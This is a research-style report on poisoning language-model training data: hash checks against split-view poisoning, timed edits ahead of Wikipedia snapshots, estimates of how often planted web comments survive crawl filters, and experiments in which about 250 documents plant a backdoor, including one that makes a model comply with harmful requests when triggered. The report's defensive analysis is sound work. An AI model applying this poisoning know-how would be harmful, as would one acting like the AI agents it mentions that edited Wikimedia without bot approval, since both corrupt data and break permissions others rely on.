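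Only some later datasets include hashes. Three collections with image addresses, MMC4-FF, OBELISC and RefinedWeb, came out in 2023, after the first version of the paper, and had none. CommonPool, from the same year, had SHA-256 hashes, which Gadre and colleagues included to guard against poisoning. In *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, the US National Security Agency also advises curators to attach a hash to every item and users to discard any item that fails the check.

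Most users of img2dataset probably still don't check the images they download against the publisher's hashes. Version 1.47.0, available in October 2026, computes and stores a SHA-256 hash of each downloaded image by default, but comparing it with the publisher's hash is a separate option that is off by default. The documentation recommends this option to people who want to be "extra safe". Someone who follows the basic instructions therefore has no protection against split-view poisoning, though the stored hashes could help them find out later which images had changed.

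LAION withdrew and reissued LAION-5B for a different reason. On December 19, 2023, a Stanford researcher reported that it contained links to suspected child sexual abuse images. LAION (2023) responded that its datasets offered only links to the public web, and took the list down for a safety review. In August 2024 it released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, with links to about 5.5 billion images. The new list is a subset of the old one, so it adds no addresses, but users must still fetch every image themselves.

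LAION (2024) argues that its hashes keep unknown images out of any training set assembled from the new list, but this is true only for people who turn the check on. LAION describes the hashes as MD5, which is older than the SHA-256 that Carlini and colleagues report, and img2dataset's example for checking such datasets also uses MD5. Cryptographers can construct two files that share an MD5 hash, but nobody has a practical way to match the hash of an existing image that someone else made. MD5 therefore still blocks the ordinary attack, in which a new domain owner replaces the old images, but a publisher starting today has no good reason to choose it.

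### What the check costs

Developers have a reason for leaving the check off. Carlini and colleagues had a copy of Conceptual Captions from 2018 and compared it with a fresh download from 2023:

- The original dataset had 3.3 million images.
- Of these, 2.9 million addresses (88%) still returned an image.
- Only 1.1 million images (33% of the original) still matched their original hash.

Turning on the check would therefore have discarded 1.8 million of the 2.9 million downloaded images, or 62%. Websites often recompress, crop or resize their images, or replace them with sharper versions, and each of these edits changes the hash. By the table's estimate, an attacker with $1,000 could have controlled about 2,600 images in this dataset, so the check would have discarded roughly 700 images for every one the attacker could have altered.

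Carlini and colleagues say that LAION made its hashes optional for this reason, since many people would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. The crawl by Oh and colleagues suggests that this is still true. They downloaded 282.9 million images, kept 147.0 million and rejected 129.8 million as too small. Only about 6 million, or 2%, were lost for any other reason. The team can't have been discarding images that failed a hash check, unless DataComp's images have changed far less than those in Conceptual Captions.

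The loss depends heavily on the age of the list. In the German academic corpus, Idahl and colleagues could still download 75% of web pages from the June 2025 crawl but only 19% of those from February 2013. A developer who downloads the listed files soon after publication, checks them, and keeps them for later projects will lose much less than one who downloads them five years later.

What the publisher hashes also matters. Idahl and colleagues identify each document by a hash of its extracted text, and their recovery tool checks newly extracted text against that hash. More than half of the PDFs they could still download were bit-for-bit identical to the archived files. Yet only 36% of these unchanged files produced exactly the stored text, because the software that reads text from page images doesn't give the same output every time. A developer who discarded every mismatch would lose most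 of the unchanged PDFs. Hashing the original file avoids this problem.

A perceptual hash summarises what a picture looks like, so a resized or recompressed copy gets the same or a very similar hash. COYO-700M includes such hashes. They are useful against accidents, such as a lapsed website that now returns an advertisement for every address. They don't stop a deliberate attacker, because a hash that tolerates harmless changes also tolerates some harmful ones. Researchers have adjusted images to fool several perceptual hash functions, and Carlini and colleagues conclude that switching to perceptual hashes would keep more images without meaningfully preventing the attack.

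NSA suggests a slower remedy, in which curators would periodically download the items on their lists again, inspect any that had changed, and remove them or flag them for review. If curators also updated the hashes of images that had changed harmlessly, developers could keep many of the images that the strict check now discards. But someone would have to decide which changes were harmless, for 1.8 million images in Conceptual Captions and possibly billions in LAION-5B. Software would have to make nearly all of those decisions, so an attacker would only need to fool the software.

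The surest fix is to store and distribute the images themselves, as YFCC100M's creators did with their collection of Flickr photos and videos. Publishers can rarely do this, for the same legal reasons that led them to use lists. As a partial version of this fix, Idahl and colleagues may give named researchers temporary access to the full text for non-commercial replication, where the law allows.

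### Why a matching hash doesn't mean a clean image

A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since the publisher hashed it. A file that was already harmful at that point will still pass the check.

The LAION-5B review is an example. LAION had computed hashes of its images in early 2023 to keep false images out. A year later, it compared them with lists of known abuse images from child-protection organisations and the Stanford researcher. This and a similar comparison of web addresses led it to remove 2,236 links. The illegal images had valid hashes, so a developer with the check turned on would have accepted any that were still online and unchanged. The hashes were useful in the review because LAION could look for known bad files without opening any images. The same method would work for poisoned images that somebody had already identified, but it can't find new ones.

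It also matters when the hashes are computed. LAION-5B draws on Common Crawl data up to September 2022, and LAION computed the hashes some months later. It had discarded its own copies of the images, so it presumably used a later download. If so, any image that was replaced after its domain changed owners in between received a hash of the replacement, which the check now accepts as the correct version. This can happen within a few months, since COYO-700M had lapsed domains on its first day. To avoid this, a publisher has to compute the hashes from the same files that it filtered.

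## Securing datasets built from scheduled snapshots

Everyone who downloads a given Wikipedia snapshot gets the same text, so lapsed domains don't threaten it in the same way. But anyone can edit most articles until the Wikimedia Foundation copies them, and the snapshot will include any vandalism present at that moment.

In what Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits an article shortly before a scheduled snapshot copies it. Suppose the attacker adds a false statement five minutes before the copy is made, and a volunteer removes it five minutes afterwards. Readers of the live site could see the statement for only ten minutes, but it remains permanently in the snapshot and in any corpus that a developer builds from it.

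An attacker can poison a Wikimedia snapshot because Wikimedia makes its snapshots on a predictable schedule, moderators need time to notice a bad edit, and nobody corrects a snapshot after publication. Without the predictable schedule, the attacker would have to edit at random times, and most vandalism is removed within minutes.

### What the 2023 estimate measured

Carlini and colleagues worked from Wikipedia's public edit records and made no edits themselves, because they thought it unethical to vandalise the site for an experiment. To measure how quickly moderators reverse edits, they searched the comments on every edit to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 for phrases that editors use when undoing a change. They assumed that each reversal undid the edit just before it. Half of the reversed edits lasted no more than about five minutes, but about 32% lasted more than an hour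 and 10% more than a day.

The team combined these times with estimates of when Wikimedia would copy each page. They counted an edit as a success only if it was made before the copy and reversed afterwards. On that basis, an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's pages in a snapshot.

The 6.5% is the chance that one timed edit to a typical page would end up in the snapshot. To poison 6.5% of the encyclopedia, an attacker would have to vandalise every article. There were about 6.5 million articles in 2022, so about 420,000 of the edits would reach the snapshot. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans those who misbehave, so Carlini and colleagues say poisoning on this scale is unlikely ever to happen. These measures are much less of an obstacle to someone who wants to alter a few dozen pages.

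In other respects the estimate is deliberately low. Where the researchers were unsure when Wikimedia had copied a page, they assumed the time least favourable to the attacker. They allowed one attempt per page, although a persistent attacker could try again after an edit was reversed. Their assumption about which edit a moderator had undone also made some bad edits look shorter-lived than they were. However, they used hindsight to choose the best margin for error in the timing, which favoured the attacker.

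The edit records also include honest mistakes that someone corrected, and they omit bad edits that nobody reversed. Because of these omissions, moderators probably miss more bad edits than these figures suggest.

The team repeated the analysis for 35 other languages. The results ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 were higher than the figure for English. This was mainly because Wikimedia copies smaller editions more regularly, which makes the timing easier to predict, rather than because moderation was weaker. A low figure doesn't mean an edition is safe, since Slovak and Slovenian scored very low partly because their pages change so rarely that the researchers couldn't tell exactly when Wikimedia had copied them.

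Carlini and colleagues wrote that 6.5% was orders of magnitude more than earlier poisoning attacks had needed, which was often about 0.01% of the training data. That comparison suits a model trained mainly on Wikipedia, such as Google's early language model BERT, which got over 75% of its words there. Olmo 3 took only 0.04% of its tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, so the comparison doesn't apply to it. Even if 6.5% of that text were entirely poisoned, the poisoned part would make up less than 0.003% of the final mix. Developers of models for other languages often depend more on Wikipedia, and the multilingual version of BERT was trained only on Wikipedia.

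### Copying in random order

One remedy is for Wikimedia to copy articles in random order. An attacker who doesn't know when a page's turn will come has to keep the bad text in place for the whole run to be sure of success. Moderators of English Wikipedia took 2.5 hours on average to reverse a bad edit. If Wikimedia spread the copying evenly over 24 hours, an edit that lasted 2.5 hours would be live for about a tenth of the run, and would have about a one in ten chance of getting into the snapshot:

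share of articles protected = 1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 89.5%

The success rate of about 10.5% under random order isn't comparable with the 6.5% estimated for Wikimedia's existing system, because the 6.5% is a lower bound that resolves most doubts against the attacker, while the 10.5% is an average. Compared with the study's rougher estimate for the existing system, based on the 32% of bad edits that last more than an hour, random order would reduce the attacker's chances by about two-thirds.

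The time before an edit was reversed also varied widely around the 2.5-hour average. An edit that lasts five minutes would almost never get into a randomly ordered snapshot, while one that lasts more than a day could get in every time. About a tenth of the reversed edits lasted more than a day, so they account for nearly all of the remaining 10.5%.

### Holding the snapshot for a day

Carlini and colleagues consider delaying publication a more comprehensive defence. Wikimedia would hold each snapshot for a day, apply any corrections that moderators made to the live site during that time, and then publish it. In the team's data, moderators had reversed 50% of bad edits after five minutes and 90% after a day, so lengthening the delay from five minutes to a day would cut the share that remains from 50% to 10%.

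The corrections would have to come from trusted moderators. Otherwise an attacker could use the waiting period to remove accurate text from the snapshot, or to undo someone else's correction. The delay would inconvenience developers very little, since building a model takes months anyway.

Unlike random order, a holding period works even if the attacker knows exactly when Wikimedia copies each page. But both miss edits that nobody notices for a day, so combining them would add little unless the holding period were longer. Such edits are most likely on quiet pages and in small language editions with few moderators. An attacker who uses several accounts to restore a bad edit each time someone reverts it would also weaken the protection from random order.

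The results also depend on whether volunteers still work as fast as they did in 2021 and 2022. An essay in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reports that new registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while the volume of edits rose by 37%. This could mean that moderation is slower, or that experienced editors and automated tools do more of the work. Researchers could settle this by repeating the count on newer edit records.

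Wikimedia also can't count on stopping every automated account immediately. In October 2026 it disclosed that AI agents it links to OpenAI had edited its projects without the required bot approval, as the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported in *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026). Most were test edits in sandboxes, practice areas that ordinary readers don't see. People would probably notice vandalism in a popular article much sooner.

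### What Wikimedia has changed

Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before Carlini and colleagues published their paper, and Carlini's team also sent them its proposed defences. Wikimedia has since built a new export system, but its engineers, who record their work publicly on a site called Phabricator, give other reasons for doing so. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025) lists the aims as guaranteeing a set level of service and retiring the old XML exports, and doesn't mention poisoning. The old system often skipped data because of software errors, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Dumps 2] Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions*.

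The new exports come from central tables instead of a fresh pass through the live database. One table, described in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025), holds the current version of every page on every Wikimedia site and is updated daily. Under the reconciliation plan, software compares the stored revisions with Wikipedia's own database, daily for recent edits and monthly for older ones, and fetches any that are missing or don't match. This catches copying errors but can't catch vandalism, because a vandal's version of a page is a genuine revision that the system is supposed to copy.

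The engineers mention neither a random copying order nor a holding period. They also don't say whether a snapshot shows every page as it stood at the same moment, so it is unclear whether the new system makes frontrunning easier or harder. The project's original plan, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I*, was to publish files with a delay of at most two days. A one-day hold would fit within that limit, but it would help only if Wikimedia used the day to apply moderators' corrections.

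In January 2026 Wikimedia decided to publish the new exports alongside the old ones and to produce both once a month instead of twice (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). An attacker now has half as many snapshots to target, but the schedule is just as regular, and a bad edit that gets into a snapshot stays in the newest one available for longer.

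The old system also remains in use. Wikimedia has deprecated two of its sets of XML files but has no plan to drop a third, pages-articles, which contains the articles without their discussion pages or editing history. One user said in the same discussion that several of their tools rely on it. Any protection the new system may provide won't extend to people who download that file.

Correcting a snapshot after publication would be difficult under either system. Universities and volunteers keep their own copies, and a Wikimedia staff member writing on Wikimedia Phabricator welcomed more of them because extra copies protect against loss. Wikimedia could replace a poisoned file on its own servers, but it couldn't recall the copies. The new exports come with SHA-256 hashes, which would let people identify a withdrawn file if Wikimedia published a warning.

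### How laboratories obtain Wikipedia now

The monthly files are still free to download, though the Wikimedia Foundation asks users to identify their software and limits each IP address to three connections at a time (*Wikimedia Downloads*). A laboratory that trains on someone else's corpus, such as Dolma 3, gets whichever snapshot the corpus's makers chose.

Large companies can also pay for Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, which supplies regularly updated snapshots and individual articles on request. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (January 2026) named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers, alongside Google and several smaller companies. Customers may use the service for search or chatbot answers as well as training, so the list doesn't establish who trains on this data. The service also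 released a packaged dataset of English and French Wikipedia for machine learning and updated it in May 2026.

Other developers crawl the live site. Wikipedia now gets more requests from automated crawlers than from people, according to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity*, and the foundation has asked AI developers to use its data services instead. Private crawlers make frontrunning harder but can still pick up vandalism by chance. A page collected this way doesn't show whether a moderator later reversed the edit.

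Wikimedia Enterprise gives customers labels that help them judge how far to trust a page. Its *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* describes a machine-learning "revert risk" score that estimates how likely an edit is to be vandalism. Another label marks articles about major breaking news, which may change rapidly. A developer could leave out high-risk versions or wait to see whether moderators keep them. The service doesn't make that decision, and its *What are Credibility Signals* says the labels are neither filters nor verdicts on whether an edit is good.

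Developers who use the free files can apply a delay themselves. Wikimedia exports the full history of each page, so a developer could wait for the next monthly release and use it to check which edits in the previous one were later reversed. For each article, the developer would choose the latest version that had stood for at least a day. This takes more storage and processing than using the current text alone, but it doesn't require Wikimedia to change anything.

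### Edits that moderators would leave alone

Random order and holding periods help only if moderators eventually reject the edit. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their defences may fail against gradual changes that look valid to human reviewers but affect a model. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) argue in *Small edits, large models* that even accurate, openly made edits might shift what a model learns. They studied 125 edits to 115 Wikipedia pages by Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group that adds sourced information about animal welfare. The edits followed Wikipedia's rules, and the researchers distinguish them from poisoning.

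In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters on 118 passages from the campaign and 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages. They estimated how much each passage had helped the model predict text about animal welfare. The ten most influential passages all came from the campaign in each of five runs, which used different orderings of the training data. For general questions about the same organisations, four to six of the top ten came from the campaign, about as many as expected by chance.

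They also trained one copy of the model on the campaign's passages and another on the unrelated ones. The first predicted animal-welfare text much better, with a perplexity of 8.4, compared with 12.4 for the second and 11.9 for the original model.

This is weak evidence that the campaign has changed any commercial model. The campaign's text made up half of the training data in the first experiment, but would be a few pages among billions in a real corpus. The comparison passages weren't about animal welfare, so other people's writing on the subject might have ranked just as high. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that better-matched comparisons are needed, and that they measured prediction rather than what a chatbot tells its users. One of the three researchers also belongs to the campaign.

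The edits show why timing defences are limited. A holding period would let them through, and it should, because Wikipedia depends on people adding accurate material about subjects they care about. But it would also let through a well-written falsehood if no moderator recognised it as false.

Common Crawl also publishes regular snapshots, but a holding period would protect them much less. Wikimedia could wait for its moderators' corrections and apply them, but nobody moderates the web as a whole. A web page may also change completely between crawls for innocent reasons, so a sudden change does not indicate tampering.

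## Estimating how much planted text survives an open web crawl

The web has no moderators and no trusted original against which a developer could check a crawled page. A crawl records what billions of pages contained when the crawler visited, and for most of them no earlier version is more authoritative than the crawled one.

Developers can't verify pages one at a time, so they need to know how likely planted text is to end up in a corpus. Website owners can publish what they like on their own sites, but an outsider may reach far more pages by posting text on other people's sites. Graf and colleagues developed a method called HALFLIFE to estimate how often such posts would end up in a corpus.

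### Three chances multiplied together

HALFLIFE divides the route into three stages. A page must accept text from outsiders, the program that extracts text from the page's code must keep the addition, and the curation pipeline must keep the page. The chance of inclusion is the product of the three, with each chance measured only on pages that passed the stage before:

P(included) = P(page accepts outside text) × P(extraction keeps it) × P(curation keeps it)

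Graf and colleagues applied this to public comments. They searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive for signs of comment software and found comments on 3.4% of them.

To avoid harming real websites, the researchers edited saved copies of the pages, replacing comments with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. They also posted comments on private installations of WordPress, the publishing software used by 85% of the pages with comments, and confirmed that the comments appeared in the extracted text. They extracted the text with Resiliparse, which the makers of Dolma 3 and DCLM also use. It kept 71.9% of the comments planted in the saved pages.

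The team then ran the extracted pages through Dolma 3's filters:

- Rules about form, such as blocklisted addresses, length, symbols and repetition, passed 28.8% of the pages.
- Tests for English passed 40.4% of those.
- A quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left.

About 5.5% of the pages passed all three. A deduplication step made no difference. The overall estimate is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

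or 0.13%, which is about one crawled page in 750. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the figures for the stages multiply to 0.13%.)

The filters barely distinguished planted comments from ordinary ones. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues do not consider significantly different from the rate for pages with planted comments. They also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on earlier attempts, but this did not significantly improve survival. These results make sense if the filters score each page as a whole. A 37-word comment hardly changes the score of a page of several hundred words, so its survival depends mostly on the rest of the page.

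### What a defender gains by tightening one stage

Because the chances multiply, halving any one of them halves the result, and halving two cuts it to a quarter. The table shows the results of some hypothetical changes.

| Change | Chance at that stage | Chance of inclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (published estimate) | – | 0.13% |
| Attacker can comment only where no account is needed | 3.4% → 0.8% | 0.03% |
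| Extraction keeps a tenth as many comments | 71.9% → 7.2% | 0.013% |
| Quality classifier passes half as many pages | 47.1% → 23.6% | 0.07% |
| Developer drops the English tests | 40.4% → 100% | 0.33% |

The second row uses a separate tally by Graf and colleagues of 372,883 pages with comment systems. Of these, 84,429 (23%) let people comment without an account. The calculation assumes that the other stages stay the same, which is only roughly true. For example, sites that let anyone comment may be lower in quality than average, so the quality classifier would reject more of them.

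The last row matters to laboratories that train on many languages. The English tests remove about 60% of the pages that reach them, but they filter by language, so they do not protect a developer who wants text in every language.

A stricter quality classifier also removes clean pages, which the table doesn't show. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-language model for phones, reports testing an additional quality filter on the text from one crawl. The loosest setting kept 48% of the words and the strictest kept 4%. If a filter removes clean and planted pages at the same rate, it reduces the number of planted documents but leaves their share of the corpus unchanged. A developer who then crawls more pages to make up the loss also restores the number of planted documents.

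Extraction is the stage where a developer could remove comments without losing the pages around them. It currently discards only 28% of planted comments, the smallest share of the three stages. Whether comments are kept depends partly on configuration. Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* documentation lists an option to treat comment sections as main content, and Trafilatura, the extractor used for FineWeb, includes comments by default.

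### How large 0.13% is

Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% estimate with Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%, and conclude that comments could affect more of the corpus than Wikipedia does. But the two percentages have different bases. Their estimate is a share of crawled pages, before filtering removes most of them, whereas the Wikipedia figure is a share of the filtered pool, in which Ettinger and colleagues count 6.67 million documents from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks among 9.97 billion.

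Comments look more important when they and Wikipedia are both measured as shares of the final mix. In Olmo 3's figures, leaving deduplication aside, about 5% of all crawled pages pass the filters, which is close to the 5.5% for pages with planted comments. If someone planted a comment on every crawled page that has comments, extraction would keep it on about 2.4% of web pages (3.4% × 71.9%). If those pages then survived as often as others, about 2% of all documents in the final mix would contain planted text, compared with 0.11% that come from Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

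The difference is much smaller when measured in tokens, because a comment takes up only a small part of a page. A 37-word comment is about 50 tokens, and the average web document in the Dolma 3 pool has about 840. Planted text would make up roughly 0.1% of the tokens in the final mix, compared with 0.04% for Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

That 0.1% is also the highest poisoning rate that Graf and colleagues used when they trained models on planted text. To match it with one short comment per page, an attacker would have to write on nearly every page Common Crawl visits that has comments. A campaign on that scale is hard to imagine, so experiments at 0.1% of tokens are weak evidence of what comments alone could do.

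A much smaller campaign could still matter if a fixed number of documents is enough, and Souly and colleagues found that about 250 could plant a backdoor. Graf and colleagues estimate how many pages an attacker would have to try by dividing the number of documents needed by the chance that each one is included in the crawl. For 250 documents, they estimate 100,000 to 1 million pages, which allows for a lower chance than they measured, and they consider this feasible with automated commenting. If the chance of inclusion is 0.13%, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages.

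About 97% of the pages in this count have no comments, so attempts to use them would fail. An attacker would therefore have to place only roughly 6,400 comments. However, Souly and colleagues designed their documents specifically for poisoning. A short comment at the bottom of someone else's article may have a weaker effect, so 250 surviving comments are not necessarily equivalent to 250 of those documents.

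### Why advertisements do not get in

Besides posting comments, strangers can put text on a page by buying advertising space, but Graf and colleagues found that this doesn't work as a way to get text into a corpus. Many sites let automated exchanges fill their advertising space, so a buyer can display a message on pages whose owners never saw it. If this method worked, it would be open to far more people than can edit a well-guarded site.

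They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl. In 92.9% of the slots, the stored page had only an empty placeholder and code that fetches an advertisement when a browser opens the page. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run such code. They couldn't classify most of the other slots, and 0.15% held image banners. They found no text advertisements.

Some crawlers do run a page's code, as a browser does, so the team revisited 10,000 of the pages with one. Most slots now filled, but 75.9% of them held a frame from another website, and browsers keep the contents of such a frame separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but the team found that none of it came from an advertiser. About two-thirds consisted of topic suggestions that Google generates when no advertisement fills the slot, and the rest was stray program code.

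The chance that an advertisement's text survives extraction is therefore practically zero, and so is the product, however many pages carry advertising. This protection is accidental, since advertising networks use separate frames for other reasons. A site that displayed its comments in separate frames would probably keep them out of most text corpora too. The result doesn't extend to sponsored articles or to advertisements that a site's owner places directly. The team left both out because the owner decides what appears.

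### How far to trust the estimate

Several things could make 0.13% too high. A page with comments must once have accepted them, but the site may since have closed the discussion or may require an account. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect server-side spam protection from a saved page. A moderator may also delete a comment before the crawler arrives. The team sampled pages that Common Crawl had already collected, so the estimate also assumes that the crawler will return after the comment appears. Of these factors, Graf and colleagues quantify only the account requirement, and they don't adjust the 0.13% for it.

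An attacker also cannot add comments to archives that Common Crawl has already published, and Olmo 3 drew on 104 of them. A campaign that began today would affect only future archives, and a developer who mixed those with older ones would dilute it. Deduplication, however, could help the attacker. When the Olmo 3 pipeline finds near-identical copies of a page, it keeps the most recent, so a copy with a new comment could replace the clean one from an earlier crawl.

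Other features of the method could make the estimate too low. The estimate is an average over randomly sampled pages, and Graf and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew more about a developer's data could do better, though they haven't measured by how much. HALFLIFE also counts each surviving page once, whereas the Olmo 3 team repeated its best-scoring text up to seven times.

The biggest uncertainty is that the figures come from one extractor and one set of filters. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same web pages through three extractors (Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText), then applied DCLM's filtering and deduplication to each set of results. Of the pages that survived, 61% survived with only one of the three extractors. Models trained on the three versions scored about the same on standard tests of language understanding, so developers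 have little reason to settle on the same extractor.

Li and colleagues recommend using several extractors and keeping every page that survives with any of them. This increased the amount of text by up to 71%, or up to 58% after another round of deduplication. The method may appeal to developers who are running short of web text, but it would give a planted page three chances to enter the training data instead of one.

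Filters differ even more. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,904 unfiltered pages from six 2026 Common Crawl archives through reconstructions of three public pipelines. C4's kept 15.3% of the pages, FineWeb's kept 8.7%, and DCLM's kept 0.2% (three or four pages). If pages with comments fared like these, and extraction still kept 71.9% of the comments, the chance of inclusion would be about 0.37% for C4, 0.21% for FineWeb and 0.005% for DCLM. The C4 and DCLM estimates differ by a factor of about 75, although the DCLM figure is based on so few pages that it could easily be off by half.

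The same experiment gives some idea of how often one planted page would reach two corpora. The team also ran 2,000 pages from FineWeb through the other pipelines. C4's kept 79.6% of them and DCLM's kept 1.2%. A page that gets into FineWeb would therefore usually pass C4's filters too, but hardly ever DCLM's, even though all three corpora start from Common Crawl.

A low overall survival rate can also understate a planted page's chances when most documents are removed because of their language. The German pipeline in *From Data to Device* kept 1.87 million of the 2.3 billion documents in its archive, or 0.08%, but more than 99% of the archive failed the language test. Of the 19.2 million documents that passed it, 9.7% survived the remaining steps, so a planted page in German would have much the same chance of surviving as an English page in an English pipeline. Graf and colleagues suggest that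 smaller languages may be easier to poison, because the same amount of planted text makes up a larger share of the available text.

Graf and colleagues only simulated their insertions, but in one case text planted on the real web reached a pretraining dataset. Some website owners use a program called Nepenthes to trap AI crawlers in an endless maze of machine-generated pages. Common Crawl captured 53 pages from one such maze in 2025, 36 of them in two archives. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched the parts of FineWeb that came from those two archives and found one of the 36 pages, with a timestamp that matched the original capture to the second.

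Their reconstruction of FineWeb's pipeline had kept 3.0% of the maze's archived pages, which predicts 1.1 survivors out of 36. The match is encouraging, but zero, two or three survivors would also have fitted the prediction. The case also tests only crawling and filtering, because the maze's owner controlled the whole site and didn't need to get the text accepted on anyone else's page.

Researchers could test the estimate for comments without planting anything, by measuring how often existing comments with known dates appear in released corpora. If HALFLIFE is right, they should appear at about the rate it predicts.

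Outsiders cannot run this test on closed laboratories, which publish neither their crawls nor their filters. A private crawler that runs each page's code could collect comments that Common Crawl misses because they load only in a browser. A laboratory could also have removed all comments years ago. Its own staff can measure how much planted text survives by adding harmless marked text to saved pages and counting how much of it comes out of their pipeline.

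## Judging how many poisoned documents are enough

One planted page among billions is very unlikely to change a model, so the danger of a poisoning campaign depends on how many pages an attacker must plant. Until late 2025, researchers usually expressed this amount as a percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, set a limit of 0.1% of tokens.

If attackers need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, larger models are harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. A common rule, called Chinchilla-optimal after a DeepMind model, sets the amount at about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 600 million parameters gets 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters gets 260 billion. If each poisoned document has 1,680 tokens, an attacker would need about 7,000 documents to make up 0.1% of the smaller model's data and 155,000 for the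 larger model's. For Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens, the attacker would need about 3.5 million.

The early experiments couldn't confirm this assumption. Souly and colleagues point out that Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so at a given percentage, every model got the same amount of poison. The results therefore fit a fixed number of poisoned documents as well as they fit a fixed percentage.

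### What happened in 72 training runs

Souly and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on Chinchilla-optimal amounts of text, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the optimal amount. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in all. The planted behaviour was the harmless gibberish backdoor.

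At every model size, the attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250. At an average of 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents come to 420,000 tokens. The table shows this as a share of each model's training data, and how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by the end of training, according to the charts in Anthropic's summary. All the increases are well above 50, the threshold for clear degradation.

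| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Approximate rise in perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The largest model trained on about 22 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the attack still worked at least as well on it. With 500 poisoned documents, all four model sizes ended with similar rises, between about 355 and 460.

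The timing also suggests that the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents. In the runs with 250 documents, the trigger had almost no effect during the first half of training. In the runs with 500, it began to work after about a quarter. In both cases, the model had seen roughly 125 poisoned documents by that point. The 600-million-parameter models needed between 150 and 250, which may be why their final result with 250 documents was the weakest.

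Souly and colleagues tested no number of poisoned documents between 100 and 250, so the often-quoted figure of 250 is not a measured minimum. The minimum for this behaviour in these models probably lies between those two numbers.

### Separating the number from the percentage

In the main runs, model size and the amount of clean text grew together, so two opposite effects could have cancelled out. The half and double runs changed only the amount of clean text. The 600-million-parameter model trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model on 20, 40 or 80 billion. At each size, the gibberish began after about the same number of poisoned documents, despite the fourfold range in clean text.

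Souly and colleagues then tested another behaviour, in which a trigger makes the model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point, using an intermediate version published by its developer, EleutherAI. They trained for 300 steps, varying the share of poisoned samples between models from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates, whatever the share.

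They also poisoned the Pythia model at three points in its training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches. (A batch is the group of samples processed before each adjustment of the weights.) With the size of the adjustments held equal, all three versions reached a high attack success rate after four entirely poisoned batches, although the last version had seen four times as much clean text as the first.

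Four batches of 1,024 samples is about 4,100 samples, far more than 250. Part of the reason may be that so many poisoned samples shared each batch. Souly and colleagues found that a model needs more poisoned samples when this happens, and they suggest that it needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. A few hundred documents scattered through billions would hardly ever share a batch, so this effect wouldn't protect a real corpus. But the comparison shows that the number of poisoned documents needed is "near-constant" only as the amount of clean data changes, and that it still depends on the behaviour and the training setup.

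The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where it could vary the amount of clean data much more widely. It fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when they came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 samples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned samples needed. For the language-switching behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned samples were enough for an attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest.

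Souly and colleagues searched for a simple equation to fit the results. For Llama they found

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*k*),

where *n* is the size of the dataset and *k* is the number of poisoned samples. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*, which is hard to tell apart from not growing at all. The equation for the Pythia runs leaves out dataset size altogether. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have produced different equations, so these are poor tools for predicting what happens in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

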